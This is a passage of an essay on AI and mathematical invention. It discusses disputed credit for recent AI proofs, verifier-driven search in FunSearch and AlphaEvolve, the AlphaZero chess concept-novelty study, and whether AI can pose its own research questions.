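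People dispute where the main ideas came from. OpenAI said it took up the problem after hearing that rivals were close to a solution. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, said OpenAI had reached its answer by the same route he and Alpöge had been following with Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Some critics accuse OpenAI of using unpublished research that mathematicians had shared with its tools, which OpenAI strongly denies. A search of published papers can't settle such a dispute. Investigators would need dated records of what the system had read, what people had suggested, and what the system had already tried. Those records would have to include abandoned attempts, since OpenAI reportedly used 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars.

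In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unpublished model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI said the others could contain errors, according to TNW. The number is almost no evidence of new concepts, since the manuscripts might share one new idea or contain none. Seeing which manuscripts other mathematicians cite in a few years, and for what, would be more informative. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) lists 50 papers that claim to resolve open problems with AI, but warns that some may contain errors or repeat earlier work.

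### Search with a fixed verifier

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind systems that Cao and Yang place at L1, make it much clearer who contributed what. People choose the problem and write the program that scores candidate solutions. The language model makes new candidates by changing earlier ones, and the best become the starting point for the next round.

In 2023 FunSearch worked on cap sets, which are easiest to understand through the card game Set. Each card has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature takes one of three values. Three cards form a "set" if, for every feature, they are all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection of cards that contains no such trio. With four features, the largest cap set has 20 cards. With eight features, the largest cap set mathematicians had found had 496 cards, and FunSearch found one with 512.

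FunSearch searched for short programs that decide which card to add next to a collection, rather than for the collections themselves, so its results could be read as well as scored. One of the programs for a related problem contained a useful symmetry, but it was FunSearch's developers who recognized this and used the symmetry to narrow the search, which led to a further improvement.

AlphaEvolve, which followed in 2025, can change longer programs. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 64 for the ordinary method and 49 for a method from 1969. The lower count is an improvement, but it doesn't show whether the method contains a reusable idea.

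This kind of search would probably have missed the unit distance construction if it had scored sets of points by the number of pairs one unit apart. The known construction overtakes Erdős's grid only in sets far too large for any computer to list, so the grid would have scored higher on every set the program could test. OpenAI's model needed an argument about infinitely many sets, and it had to judge which unfinished arguments were worth continuing without being given a score for them. It still had a clear standard for the finished proof, which had to be valid.

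### Chess concepts that people did not have

In mathematics, experts read and debate an idea to decide whether it is new. In 2023, Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues tried to measure directly the novelty of concepts in AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without human games, so any chess concepts it learned came from that training and the rules of the game.

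1. **Find candidate concepts.** The researchers compared lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with ones it rejected. They looked for a direction in its activations that separated the two, and treated that direction as a possible concept.
2. **Measure novelty.** They recorded the network's activations on positions from human games and from AlphaZero's own games, and found the main directions of variation in each collection. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games reproduced it more accurately. For example, suppose a concept has the direction (0.6, 0.8), human games vary only along the first axis, and AlphaZero's games vary only along the second. The human direction misses 0.8² = 0.64 of the concept, and AlphaZero's direction misses 0.6² = 0.36, so the concept counts as new.
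3. **Check that it can be taught.** They trained a weaker version of the network on positions that illustrated the concept, then tested whether it chose AlphaZero's moves in other positions where the concept applied.
4. **Teach it to people.** Four grandmasters tried to find the best moves in a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then attempted new positions based on the same concepts.

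All four grandmasters did better on the second set. Their comments also showed a partial understanding of AlphaZero's plans, according to 72news.ru, which relayed an extract from a book by the science journalist Grace Huckins. With only four players, some of the improvement could have come from practice or easier positions. In a larger study, researchers could teach each concept to half of the players and test everyone on the same positions.

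The measure of novelty is also limited because it is based on the games people have played, not everything they know. An idea could therefore score as new even though players understand it, if they rarely get the chance to use it. A direction that human games represent poorly could also be an unusual mixture of familiar ideas. Teaching helps with this second problem, because an accidental mixture is unlikely to improve anyone's play in new positions.

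Even so, this is better evidence of invention than most of the mathematical results. Nobody supplied the concepts, the researchers compared them with human practice, and two kinds of learner could use them. AlphaZero formed them while its weights were changing, so they aren't evidence about whether a model can invent concepts after training. During training, AlphaZero kept whatever helped it win under the fixed rules of chess, and the researchers then selected the concepts that were new and teachable.

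Kim acknowledges that chess puzzles have no obvious counterpart in science. A grandmaster can benefit from a concept by playing a better move, but a scientist also has to explain the concept to colleagues. The physicist Mario Krenn expects computers to produce solutions in physics that physicists can no longer understand, though he thinks AI could also help break those solutions into manageable parts. Researchers could look for parts of the Riemann proof that improve how mathematicians solve other problems, and teach those first.

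### Whether AI can choose its own problems

Many people accept that AI can now solve hard problems but think humans still have to decide which ones are worth solving. OpenAI wrote in its announcement of the unit distance result, "People choose the problems that matter." Choosing problems is relevant to conceptual change because a good new question often needs a new concept. For example, nobody could ask whether two isotopes of an element differ chemically until someone had distinguished "isotope" from "element".

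The record so far mostly supports this view. Erdős, Riemann, Aaronson and Ambainis posed the problems, and people assigned them to the models. Fourteen of the 50 claimed solutions in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* concern Erdős's questions. Daniel Litt, who checked the unit distance proof, observes that the best autonomous results have come from running models through lists of problems, whereas a mathematician picks a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply.

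Physics offers similar evidence. According to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*, John Sous of Yale expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however hard. He thinks interesting physics begins earlier, when someone meets something confusing and builds a model to explain it. Bigganchinta, a Bengali science magazine, reports that researchers credited GPT-6 Astra with solving 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems, all written by people.

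But this record is biased by what people ask AI to do. A company that wants to demonstrate its model will choose famous open problems, because everyone can see that solving one is an achievement. If a model proposed an excellent new question, few people would notice at first. So the lack of famous problems posed by AI is only weak evidence that AI can't pose them.

Solving a problem also involves smaller choices. The model that disproved Erdős's conjecture had to decide whether to seek a proof or a counterexample, and then which number systems to try. Its written reasoning included the sentence "Number fields deserve a closer look." In another of *Bigganchinta*'s examples, the physicist Nathaniel Craig had the idea of combining two mathematical methods. Astra carried out the calculations and, when Craig got stuck, suggested a better way to keep the equations from going to infinity. Choosing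 a useful subproblem is like choosing a problem, but easier, because the original goal provides a test of the choice.

Opinions about AI's future abilities are fairly similar. Gowers guesses that AI will soon be good at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions. PSI regards formulating new questions as the next task for AI. In Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, some mathematicians say that AI may eventually invent whole fields of study. These are predictions, and PSI sells research tools, but nobody has identified a reason why a system that can solve problems could never pose them.

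Choosing problems is also different from revising concepts. Many good mathematicians spend their careers on questions that other people posed, and they can invent new concepts to answer them. A program can generate any number of new questions by randomly changing old ones, much as Lenat's Automated Mathematician did with its Lisp programs. The hard part is telling which questions deserve years of work, a point Shalyt and colleagues make about new ideas.

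A tester could check for new concepts without waiting for a famous result. She would give a system and a group of specialists the same recent papers and ask each to propose five research questions, with reasons. The system would have to choose its five before anyone saw its other candidates. Other specialists would judge the questions without knowing who wrote them, and work on some of them for a fixed time. A few years later, the tester could count how many questions led to results that researchers used elsewhere, and check whether any required a definition that the original papers lacked.
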